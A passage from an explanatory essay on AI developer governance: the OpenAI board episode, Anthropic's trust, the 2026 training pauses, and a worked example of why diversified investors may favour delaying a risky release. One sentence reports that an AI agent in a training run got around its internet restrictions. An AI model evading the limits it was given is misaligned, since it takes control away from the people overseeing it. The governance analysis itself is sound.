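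Poor preparation probably made the revolt larger and faster. But better preparation wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from offering everyone a job, or removed the employees' interest in the share sale. A stronger case might have persuaded enough people to stay, but one failed attempt isn't enough evidence to tell. The directors weren't completely defeated, since Altman stayed off the board for almost four months and had to accept an outside investigation.

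The fund-backed boards in eastern Europe had an easier time dismissing chief executives. The funds had their own money invested, and probably few of the chief executives had a wealthy partner ready to hire all the staff. At a frontier AI developer, directors may need support from employees and the suppliers of computing power as well as a majority of votes. Anthropic's trust has never publicly faced a comparable test, and its directors would have similar problems if the staff sided with Amodei.

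### Who decided on the pauses in 2026?

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 could show whether its new board works better. In September the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

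These decisions suggest that OpenAI will sometimes accept delays and lost sales, but they don't show who insisted on it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, management decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and the board could review and reverse that decision. Management could therefore have stopped a release without any director asking it to. It is unclear whether the safety committee ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards, but that isn't evidence that the directors did nothing.

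Judging the board's part would require knowing when directors learned of each incident, whether they heard about it from anyone besides management, and whether they changed management's plans. The same information would help in judging Anthropic's board. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's models are safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise doesn't show whether the board would hold him to it.

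### Would investors want to reduce catastrophic risk?

Giving investors more votes and board seats would make AI developers more like buyouts. It would help with safety only if the investors wanted what the public wants. They would have some reason to, because a serious accident could destroy the company and their stake. But the damage from an AI catastrophe could be far greater than what they had invested.

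Suppose a developer worth $1,100 billion can release a new model now or spend another year testing it. Releasing it now raises the company's value to $1,200 billion but brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $20,000 billion of damage to everyone else. On average, people outside the company lose $200 billion. The company's average value, however, rises to

$$0.99\times1{,}200=1{,}188$$

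billion dollars, a gain of $88 billion for the shareholders. Stricter liability would barely change this, because the company would have at most $1,200 billion to pay with, or 6% of the damage.

The answer changes for an investor who also owns many other things. Suppose the catastrophe would cut the value of all other investments by 20%. If a fraction $w$ of someone's wealth is in the developer, releasing the model now changes that person's wealth on average by

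$$w\times8\%-(1-w)\times0.2\%.$$

| Share of wealth in the developer | Average effect of releasing now |
|---|---|
| 100% | +8.0% |
| 5% | +0.2% |
| 1% | −0.1% |

With these made-up numbers, an investor with less than about 2.4% of their wealth in the developer would rather wait. A pension fund that owns a little of everything may therefore guard against this kind of risk better than a founder or a specialist fund would. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of Amazon's market value in November, according to Asianet Newsable, so in this example Amazon would still prefer the release. Diversification has the opposite effect in Broughman and Wansley's argument about venture funds, because spreading money across many companies protects an investor from one start-up's failure but not from a disaster that damages the whole economy.

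The investors with the best reason to be careful are often the least involved. Mutual funds rarely hold a board seat, even when they are the largest shareholder. A pension fund with a small stake in Anthropic would have little chance of outvoting the co-founders.

Competition weakens even the diversified investor's case for waiting. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, a company that delays gives up the profit and leaves most of the risk in place. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will admit the outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. An investor with stakes in several developers might help, since it loses less when customers move from one to another. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so it has some interest in both companies surviving a slower race, though it presumably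 also wants its own models to win.

Amazon and Google also sell computing power to Anthropic, so if Anthropic trained fewer models, they could lose sales as well as gains on their shares. Unlike a buyout fund, a supplier can profit from spending that doesn't help the company. Directors from Amazon or Google would bring a great deal of technical knowledge, and some might spot a danger that a banker would miss, but they would also have a reason to keep the training runs going.

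Trustees with no shares don't have that conflict. Anthropic chose people without a financial interest for this reason, and it warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, The Straits Times reports. But these trustees also lose no money if they fail to notice a problem. OpenAI's foundation is in between. A catastrophe could wipe out most of its endowment, but a profitable release would give it more to spend on good causes.
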